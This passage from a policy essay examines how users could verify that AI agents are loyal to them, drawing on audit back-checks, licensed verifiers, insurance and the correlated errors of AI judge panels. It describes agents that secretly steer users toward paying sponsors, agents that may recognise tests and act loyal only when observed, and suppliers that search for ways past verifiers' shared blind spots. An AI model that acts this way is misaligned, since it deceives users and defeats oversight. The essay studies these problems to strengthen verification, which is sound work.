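Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.11 to 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

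This is probably because the regulator acted on large violations far more often than small ones, and honest audits reduced pollution only where it was ready to act on them. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.

The colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so the researchers could check an auditor's accuracy just by comparing two sets of numbers. Whoever runs such a scheme therefore does not need to be more skilled than the auditors, provided that someone else with the same skills has no reason to lie. Duflo and colleagues note that back-checks work much like the secret tests in Rahman's contract. Because pollution varies by itself, nobody has to misbehave on purpose to test the auditors.

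The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment could not separate their effects, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on each other. Auditors would take the higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated their readings, and back-checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also warn that the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run longer.

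The experiment also relied on the researchers behind the back-checkers. These researchers assigned the auditors, raised the money and wanted accurate figures. A permanent scheme would need a public body to take their place, but being public would not be enough. Gujarat already had a public regulator and a High Court that had ordered the audits, and the system still produced false reports.

### When cheating is harder to detect than smoke

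A back-check deters false reports only if it can tell them from true ones. Suppose a back-check happens with probability p. It exposes a false report with probability d, and it wrongly contradicts an honest report with probability f. If a verifier would gain G by passing a disloyal agent, the penalty L must satisfy

p(d − f)L ≥ G.

Suppose that passing a disloyal agent is worth $100,000 to the verifier, that one case in five gets a back-check, and that back-checks wrongly contradict 2% of honest reports.

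| Chance that a back-check exposes a false report | Penalty needed | Expected cost of wrongful penalties to an honest verifier, per case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $568,000 | $2,300 |
| 10% | $6.25 million | $25,000 |
| 4% | $25 million | $100,000 |
| 2% | No penalty works | – |

Smoke probably belongs near the top of this table. Honest verifiers near the bottom would lose so much to wrongful penalties that many would leave the business. More frequent back-checks would not help them. If the anchor checked every case, it could cut each penalty to a fifth, but honest verifiers would be penalized five times as often. Their expected cost is fG/(d − f), which depends only on the size of the temptation and the quality of the back-check.

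In one respect, agents are easier to back-check than chimneys, because a tester can repeat the same task with only the sponsor changed. Suppose a loyal agent recommends a particular insurer half the time, and a disloyal one recommends it 60% of the time when the insurer pays a commission. A single trial is weak evidence of which kind an agent is. With 1,000 trials and a 55% cutoff, a tester would classify either agent correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

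That works only if the agent behaves normally during the test. Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A capable agent might likewise recognise an artificial request and give unusually loyal advice.

Inspecting records from real purchases would be the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit. A public institution has an advantage over a private tester here because it could order a supplier to produce its recommendations to 100,000 customers and its contracts with insurers. If one insurer's share of recommendations rose from 10% to 25% in the month after it began paying the supplier a commission, the regulator could ask the supplier to explain the increase without needing to know which policy was best for any customer.

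This method would miss a supplier that had favoured its own insurance from the start, because there would be no earlier period for comparison. It also relies on complete records. As agents take over more of the work, AI systems may produce the supplier's records, so the regulator should compare them with records from insurers and banks.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government could also be the trusted end point without testing any agents itself. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and holds them to safety standards, and AI developers have to buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning behind this and similar proposals. Legislators know less about AI than the companies do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers work more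 closely with the technology and could compete to improve their tests.

Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes and that perfect rules are the wrong aim.

The federal version of the idea is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its main verification rules would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a verifier licensed by an official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the bill's safety standard, unless it had identified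 the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session but that similar bills are likely. Connecticut enacted a multi-year pilot in the spring of 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not protect them completely.

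Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes the legal protection Fathom has in mind. A court would presume that a certified company had taken enough care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it weakens liability, one of the ways users can hold anyone to account. If Mara sued a certified supplier, she would have to show that a state-approved expert was wrong about an agent she doesn't understand.

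The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers too. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless might lose its licence but would not have to compensate anybody.

AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Gujarat's plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the audits were badly misleading. Supporters can answer that a government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but the threat of losing their certificates had little effect on Gujarat's auditors because nobody routinely repeated their readings.

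Waiting for accidents to reveal which verifiers are lenient would be unwise. If a lenient verifier's clients had a 1% chance each year of a failure serious enough to expose it, the verifier would have about a 90% chance of keeping its licence for ten years. Disloyalty to users may be far more common than catastrophe, but it doesn't cause an accident that could be investigated.

The bill contains the beginnings of a better system. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest, and it could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. These reassessments would work like back-checks if officials ordered them for a random sample, but the bill leaves that to their judgement. The bill also provides for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan, and it bans tying the auditor's pay to the result. But a developer could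 still pick a more lenient auditor the following year.

The Gujarat results suggest a fairly simple change, in which developers could pay a levy into a central pool and the licensing office could assign the verifiers. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose their verifiers.

Assigning verifiers would be harder for AI than for pollution, because a verifier may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such work. Having too few verifiers would also be a problem. If a state had only five, every supplier would know them all and could try to win their favour in advance, perhaps by offering them other work.

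### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, so it has a reason to test models carefully and to charge reckless developers more. Someone would still have to check that the insurer could pay its claims, but financial regulators already do that, and it is much easier than judging an AI system.

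Some disasters would be too large for any private insurer to cover. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme that every developer using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk.

Insurers struggle to price risks that have rarely or never materialised. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and that they are increasingly excluding AI from their policies. Its proposed remedies include a federal database of AI incidents and licences for independent verifiers, so insurance may complement verification more than replace it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is optimistic about insurance but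 accepts that insurers cannot reward good behaviour if they can't model the risks. An essay from LawAI, whose author works for an AI insurance company, asks whether insurers would prevent harm or just help their customers avoid liability.

Even well-priced insurance would do little for Mara, because an insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim. Among 1,000 people in her position, the 100 with disloyal agents lose a total of $100,000 a year. If one victim in a hundred notices, the insurer pays out $1,000. Ending disloyalty would save it at most that amount, so it would spend very little on looking for it. Insurance works better for harms that victims are sure to notice.

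### Rules that protect users and rules that prevent catastrophes

Genasci Smith and colleagues see a similar problem with lawsuits. They doubt that users could enforce a duty of loyalty by themselves, since a user rarely sees the breach and usually loses only a small amount. They want Congress to create the duty anyway, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare, and they want regulators and standards bodies to support it. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no money with which to pay damages. It would include at least four obligations:

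- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions.
- They would not let agents steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They would use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to something else.
- They would obtain the user's consent before an agent took certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

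Some of these rules would suit an anchor with limited technical skill. In the brief's example, a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. A regulator enforcing a similar rule against secret commissions would need to find the commission, but not prove that Mara could have had a better policy.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. However, the 2024 AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do or how much money customers would make, and none involved an agent that secretly favoured its supplier.

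The draft AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would address loyalty directly by banning agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense. Providers of agents would also register with the FTC, which would list those meeting basic privacy and security standards. The government's standards institute would have to develop ways of verifying an agent's identity and authority, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft doesn't require providers to adopt them. If a supplier were on the FTC's list, Mara would know something about its security, but the listing alone wouldn't show that anyone had tested the supplier's agent for loyalty. The proposal was still a discussion draft in August.

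Certification is at an even earlier stage. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* recounts a meeting with the GliaNet Alliance about a possible "Loyal Agent" mark. Participants disagreed about whether an agent should only avoid harming its user or also advance the user's interests, and about whether the mark should have three levels of loyalty or be pass/fail. They also left open who would award it, which could be Consumer Reports or a new professional association, for example.

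Meanwhile, developers are admitting more outside auditors, but to look for other dangers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January.

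Some developers have let assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

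Unlike these assessors, bank examiners do not need the bank's permission to enter, and they report to a regulator that can punish it. The AI companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them. This arrangement is much better than no access, but the assessors have to rely on publicity where a bank regulator could issue an order.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
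|---|---|---|
| Draft AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft in August | Privacy, security and loyalty to users |
| Duty proposed by Genasci Smith and colleagues | Proposal | Loyalty to users |
| "Loyal Agent" mark | Early discussion | Loyalty to users |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois audit law | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risk |
| White House deadlines | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | Model safety and control |
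| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Under way | Model safety and control |

Everything in the table that addresses loyalty is a draft, a proposal or a discussion, although Connecticut's pilot might eventually cover it because a consumer-protection department will run the pilot. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes or loss of control. If a million users each lost $1,000 to steering, the losses would total $1 billion, but they would probably not count as a single incident, and steering such as recommending a poor insurance policy is not usually theft.

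Auditors of model safety could also examine an agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong with the behaviour that harms Mara. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the new controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But an agent that sends Mara to its supplier's partner is doing what its supplier expects.

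Safety audits could make loyalty audits cheaper, because much of the cost comes from gaining access, training staff and agreeing on confidentiality. Once assessors are working inside a company, a law could require them to test for steering as well, though they would need different tests and access to the company's commercial contracts.

### Capture, political control and a single point of failure

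An industry can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Officials may hope for better-paid jobs with the suppliers, or rely on the suppliers' advice for so long that they come to share their outlook. The danger is particularly serious for AI regulators because so few people outside the industry understand the technology.

The best reply is to divide the work among several bodies. In Gujarat, one group assigned the auditors, private firms took the readings, colleges repeated some of them, and the regulator imposed the penalties. The owner of a polluting plant would have had to win over an auditor he had not chosen and a college that might or might not visit. The FRONTIER Act includes a modest check of this kind. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry.

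Political control is a different threat, because the government may itself want to steer users. An agent that favours the ruling party's position when its user asks about a tax proposal is disloyal, and a verifier that owes its licence to that party may hesitate to fail the agent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, would appoint the official who licenses verifiers.

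Some political influence over a regulator is unavoidable. It is even desirable, because voters can't hold a regulator to account if nobody they elect has power over it. Elected politicians should be able to set the rules in public, but not to influence individual verdicts in private. Publishing the verdicts and the methods behind them would make private pressure easier to spot. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their assessment reports, but would allow redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons. It would also exempt the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests.

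Politicians can also remove an anchor lawfully. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. A user who had planned to rely on the original law would have had to reconsider that plan.

A single anchor also creates a single point of failure. Suppose the anchor has a 5% chance of being captured and, if it is, every verifier below it passes every agent. The chance that a certified agent is disloyal rises only from 3.2% to about 3.6%, and Mara's expected loss rises from $32 to $36 a year. Considering only her losses, an imperfect anchor is still far better than none.

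If the public institution that anchors trust were captured, all users would suffer at once. Among a million people in Mara's position, another 70,000 disloyal agents would get through, costing users a further $70 million a year. Few people could notice, because every verifier would depend on the same institution.

Overlapping authorities reduce this danger. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive verifiers' reports and sue developers for breaking the rules. But if the federal attorney general later brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended, so a federal government that wanted to protect a developer could bring a weak case and prolong it. A state would be a more dependable backup if it had its own budget and tests and could publish the results whatever the federal government did.

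## Many verifiers and the problem of shared errors

Mara could hire several verifiers instead of looking for one she can trust. She would not need to know which was reliable, because if one missed her agent's bias, another would probably catch it. But this works only if the verifiers make different mistakes, because if they all miss the same disloyal agents, she learns no more from nine certificates than from one.

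The classic argument for relying on many judgments instead of one is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a yes-or-no question when each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each verifier is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time, a vote of nine about 90%, and a vote of 25 about 98%.

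Independence means that, for a given true answer, one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. This is a demanding condition, because verifiers who find the same cases hard will break it even if they have never heard of each other. The theorem also implies that when independent verifiers are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each of nine verifiers has only a 30% chance of spotting a cleverly hidden commission, a majority of them will spot it about 10% of the time, so Mara would do better with one.

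### When agreement is evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a novice can learn from agreement among several experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from the followers, however many there are. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same source.

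Goldman turned this into a test. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim H, and then expert Y endorses it too. Y's opinion is extra evidence only if

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is false).

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases, Y's opinion adds no evidence about whether X is right.

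Y can pass this test by investigating separately, or by examining X's reasons critically before agreeing. For Mara, the second verifier could run its own tests on her agent or check the first verifier's work for faults. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes reasonably expect this of scientists, who like to criticise each other. He also warned that people in the same field often take their opinions from a common third source. The same could be true of AI models from different companies, because they learn from much of the same text.

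Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. At least one exception is plausible. If a follower chose the guru after comparing many gurus' records, the choice is itself evidence about the guru. But Mara would have to know how the follower chose, which is no easier to find out than whether the follower is independent.

### How many alarms should it take?

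Mara also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Under majority rule, she rejects an agent if most of her verifiers object to it, so most of them must be honest and competent. Under a one-alarm rule, she rejects it if any verifier objects. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that worked like this. Two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the lights turned red.

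The one-alarm rule is much less vulnerable to capture than majority voting. If five of Mara's nine verifiers are captured and pass everything, a majority vote will pass every disloyal agent. Under the one-alarm rule, the four honest verifiers would still catch more than 99% of disloyal agents if each misses 30% of them independently.

The drawback is false alarms. So far Mara's verifier has never flagged a loyal agent, but suppose that each verifier wrongly flags 5% of them, and that each false alarm costs the user $50 worth of time to find another agent. A disloyal agent that passes still costs $1,000 a year. For 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disloyal agents, nine verifiers with independent errors would give these results:

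| Alarms needed to reject an agent | Disloyal agents that pass (of 100) | Loyal agents rejected (of 900) | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 30 | 45 | $32 |
| 1 of 9 | 0.002 | 333 | $17 |
| 2 of 9 | 0.04 | 64 | $3 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.4 | 8 | $1 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 10 | 0.03 | $10 |

The one-alarm rule lets through almost no disloyal agents, but it rejects more than a third of loyal ones. It would also let a single verifier working for a rival supplier block every agent on the market. Requiring three alarms is the best choice here, provided the verifiers' errors are independent.

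### What shared errors cost

Two formulas describe how much is lost when verifiers make the same mistakes. The first gives the effective number of verifiers, meaning how many fully independent verifiers would give as much information as the actual panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the size of the panel and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two members. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the two always err together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Correlation makes the average of k votes noisier by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ in its variance, so the panel is worth fewer votes by the same factor.

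*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. Nine verifiers with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more verifiers with the same correlation hardly helps, since even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The second formula gives the chance that two particular verifiers both err on the same case:

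p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is how often they would err together by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap caused by whatever they have in common.

One verifier that misses 30% of disloyal agents cuts Mara's expected loss from $100 a year to $30, averaged over everyone who uses it, not just those whose agent passed. If a second verifier has the same miss rate and its errors are independent, both miss 9% of disloyal agents and the loss falls to $9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both miss 0.09 + 0.391 × 0.21, or about 17%, and the loss falls only to about $17. The second verifier then misses 57% of the disloyal agents that got past the first, rather than 30%. It still passes Goldman's test, but by a smaller margin.

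Correlation also changes which voting rule is best. Suppose that some disloyal agents are harder to catch than others, and some loyal ones look more suspicious, so that any two of the nine verifiers have a correlation of 0.391 in both their misses and their false alarms. A standard statistical model of this situation, the beta-binomial, gives these results:

| Alarms needed to reject an agent | Disloyal agents that pass (of 100) | Loyal agents rejected (of 900) | Average cost per person |
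|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 4 | 145 | $11 |
| 2 of 9 | 9 | 89 | $13 |
| 3 of 9 | 14 | 60 | $17 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 26 | 29 | $28 |

A majority of nine is now hardly better than a single verifier, which misses 30. The one-alarm rule becomes the cheapest, because Mara can't count on a second alarm when an agent is hard to catch, and the false alarms now tend to fall on the same loyal agents instead of being spread among many.

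Misses and false alarms may not be equally correlated in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studied this with 28 models, which cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items known to be good or bad.

The average correlation between models can also be a poor guide to how often they all fail together. Chen (2026) looked at 15 leading models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Another standard statistical model used their average correlation to predict that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. Anyone relying on a one-alarm rule should therefore directly measure how often all the verifiers are wrong together.

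### How often separate verifiers make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested the underlying assumption that the programs would fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs to determine whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs.

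Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The students had made the same mistakes without copying each other, such as remembering only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

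Kohli did something similar with language models. He gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and the majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, and the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

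Two other sets of sentences gave similar results, with the nine models worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Panels of ten human answers to the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, but this comparison favors the human panels. The annotators' majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake made by most of them could not be counted.

A panel of verifiers can be useful even when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping products. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any of its members.

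### Stronger models and more varied ones

The evidence suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%, although that is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the study accounted for whether they had the same developer.

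Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even when those models were no more accurate. So a verifier that resembles Mara's agent may be too lenient with it, even if no one intends this.

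These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight models.

Mara should care less about the correlation than about how often her verifiers are wrong together, which also depends on their accuracy. The three strong judges were wrong only about 8% of the time, and the weak judges about 34%. By the joint-error formula, two strong judges would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs and two weak judges on about 16%, so the strong judges were clearly the better choice on this test. On a second set of answers, however, the strong judges were wrong 29% of the time and the weak ones 35%. There the formula gives 21% for two strong judges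 and 19% for two weak ones, because the strong judges' errors were more correlated, which cancelled out their advantage in accuracy.

*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI will remove individual errors faster than shared ones. If so, the total number of errors will fall, but the proportion that are shared will rise. Mara would benefit if the total falls quickly enough, as it might for competence. It is less clear that verifiers will miss fewer disloyal agents, because the agents they check will also be improving.

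*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing models from different companies helped very little against shared errors. The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

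This follows from the formula, because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes. The rest came from both verifiers being wrong fairly often, which changing the correlation did not affect. Individual pairs differed far more than the averages did, with both verifiers accepting the same false claim anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of the time. Mara would therefore do better to choose a pair that shares few mistakes on a relevant test than to choose two verifiers because they are from different brands.

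A different kind of AI system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two judges that write no text and only return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When one, Jev, was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other judge, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unwritten habits of the human raters, since Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did on most of the graded tests.

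Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak judges. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main test, the three strongest judges alone made slightly better decisions than the mixed panel, because independent opinions are of little use if they are often wrong.

### Adding a different kind of evidence

Verifiers are more likely to fail separately if they look at different evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tried this with seven AI judges that read 3,241 programs and voted on whether each one worked. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on about a fifth of its tests.

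The extra evidence raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the judges had split four to three, even though the panel's effective number did not change measurably. It could not change the outcome of any other vote, because changing one vote out of seven can reverse only a four-to-three decision. Running the tests only after four-to-three votes would therefore save money. This required tests for only 16% of the programs and raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the winning side.

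But ignoring the judges and relying only on the tests did even better, at 87.6%. Most of the panel's mistakes (370 of 569) came when the vote was not close, so one more vote could not have corrected them. Good evidence of a different kind should therefore be able to overrule a panel.

For Mara, that evidence might be a record of the commissions her supplier receives. If nine AI verifiers approve her agent's choice of insurer and an accountant finds that the insurer pays for recommendations, she should not count this as nine votes to one. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual claims. When the judges agree on an approval that seems likely to reflect a shared mistake, it sends the approval for a further check against source material.

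### Honest mistakes and deliberate steering

All of these studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers. None measured how well verifiers detect disloyalty, and nobody wrote Kohli's sentences to fool a judge. The correlation of 0.391 is therefore only a proxy for the correlation in Mara's case, which could be higher or lower. Detecting an undisclosed sponsor may be easier than deciding what an ambiguous sentence implies.

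A stronger reason to expect worse results is that a supplier that wants to steer users can try different methods and keep the one that works. Suppose it tries 20, and Mara uses nine verifiers with a one-alarm rule. If the verifiers miss 30% of disloyal agents independently, the chance that any of the 20 methods gets past all nine is about 0.04%. If their errors are correlated as in the table above, each method has a 4% chance of getting past all nine, and the supplier has a 56% chance of finding at least one that does. This can happen even if no verifier is captured and the verifiers have no contact with each other, so collusion is a separate problem.

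Averaging the verifiers' scores would not prevent this. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that averaging reduces the errors that differ between evaluators, but not those that all of them make. A supplier searching for a way past the verifiers would find these shared errors.

The search works only if the supplier can test each method against the verifiers or something similar. Mara would be better protected if she, or someone acting for her, chose the verifiers at random after the supplier released the agent. But if most capable models share the same blind spots, the supplier can test its methods on any of them. A more capable agent might discover a shared blind spot by itself during training, if its developer rewards it for sales and penalises it only when a verifier objects.

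### How Mara could learn whether her verifiers are independent

Mara can't discover shared errors from how often her verifiers agree. Two excellent verifiers agree almost all the time, and so do two that make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases if the verifiers are consistent. When both accept one claim and reject its opposite, they may both be right or both be wrong.

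But Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch inconsistent verifiers that Mara could use without any expertise. She could ask two verifiers whether policy A is better for her than policy B, and separately whether B is better than A. If both verifiers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. In the team's experiments with written answers, this kind of check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors after the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Passing the check means little, however, because a verifier that always prefers the sponsored policy will also give consistent answers.

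To learn more, Mara needs cases where someone knows whether an agent is loyal. A public agency that plants disloyal agents to test one verifier could test several verifiers on the same agents and publish how often they all miss. Two hundred planted agents would usually be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 17% from one of 9%, and Kohli's estimates of the effective number also stabilized after about 200 questions.

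This restarts the regress, because Mara must now rely on whoever plants the agents. But she needs less from them, mainly an honest record of which agents they made disloyal. One honest tester could also serve millions of users. So a group of verifiers can spare Mara from having to trust any one of them, but she still needs an anchor, or some other source of known cases, to judge how reliable their agreement is.

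Her tester would have to keep repeating the work, because independence on one task may not carry over to another. Two verifiers that fail separately on loans might fail together on insurance. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 different tasks and another measure of error, and reported a correlation of only 0.12 between the two.

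Testing also becomes impractical just when the verifiers seem good enough. If two verifiers each miss 1% of disloyal agents independently, both miss one in 10,000. A tester who planted 30,000 disloyal agents would expect to see only three joint misses, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Butler and Finelli made the same point about the software that keeps aircraft flying in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when reliability must be this high, and that the arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

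## Many verifiers and the problem of shared interests

Verifiers that make different mistakes can still fail Mara together. The same party may pay or control them all. They may collude against her when they should be checking each other. Or each may skip the hard part of the inspection because it expects another to do it. Banning contact between verifiers might hinder collusion, but it would not address the other two problems, which can arise without any agreement between verifiers.

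### One interest behind every verifier

Suppose Mara picks nine verifiers with different names. Several might rent their underlying model from her supplier, others might depend on fees the supplier pays them, and the rest might belong to an investment fund that owns part of the supplier.

Say there is a 5% chance that one interest controls all of them, in which case they pass every agent. Otherwise each misses 30% of disloyal agents independently and never flags a loyal one. If Mara uses the one-alarm rule, the share of disloyal agents that get past k verifiers is

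0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ᵏ.

| Verifiers | Miss rate without common control | Miss rate with a 5% chance of it | Mara's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | $33.50 |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | $13.55 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | $7.57 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% | $5.23 |
| 9 | 0.002% | 5.0% | $5.00 |

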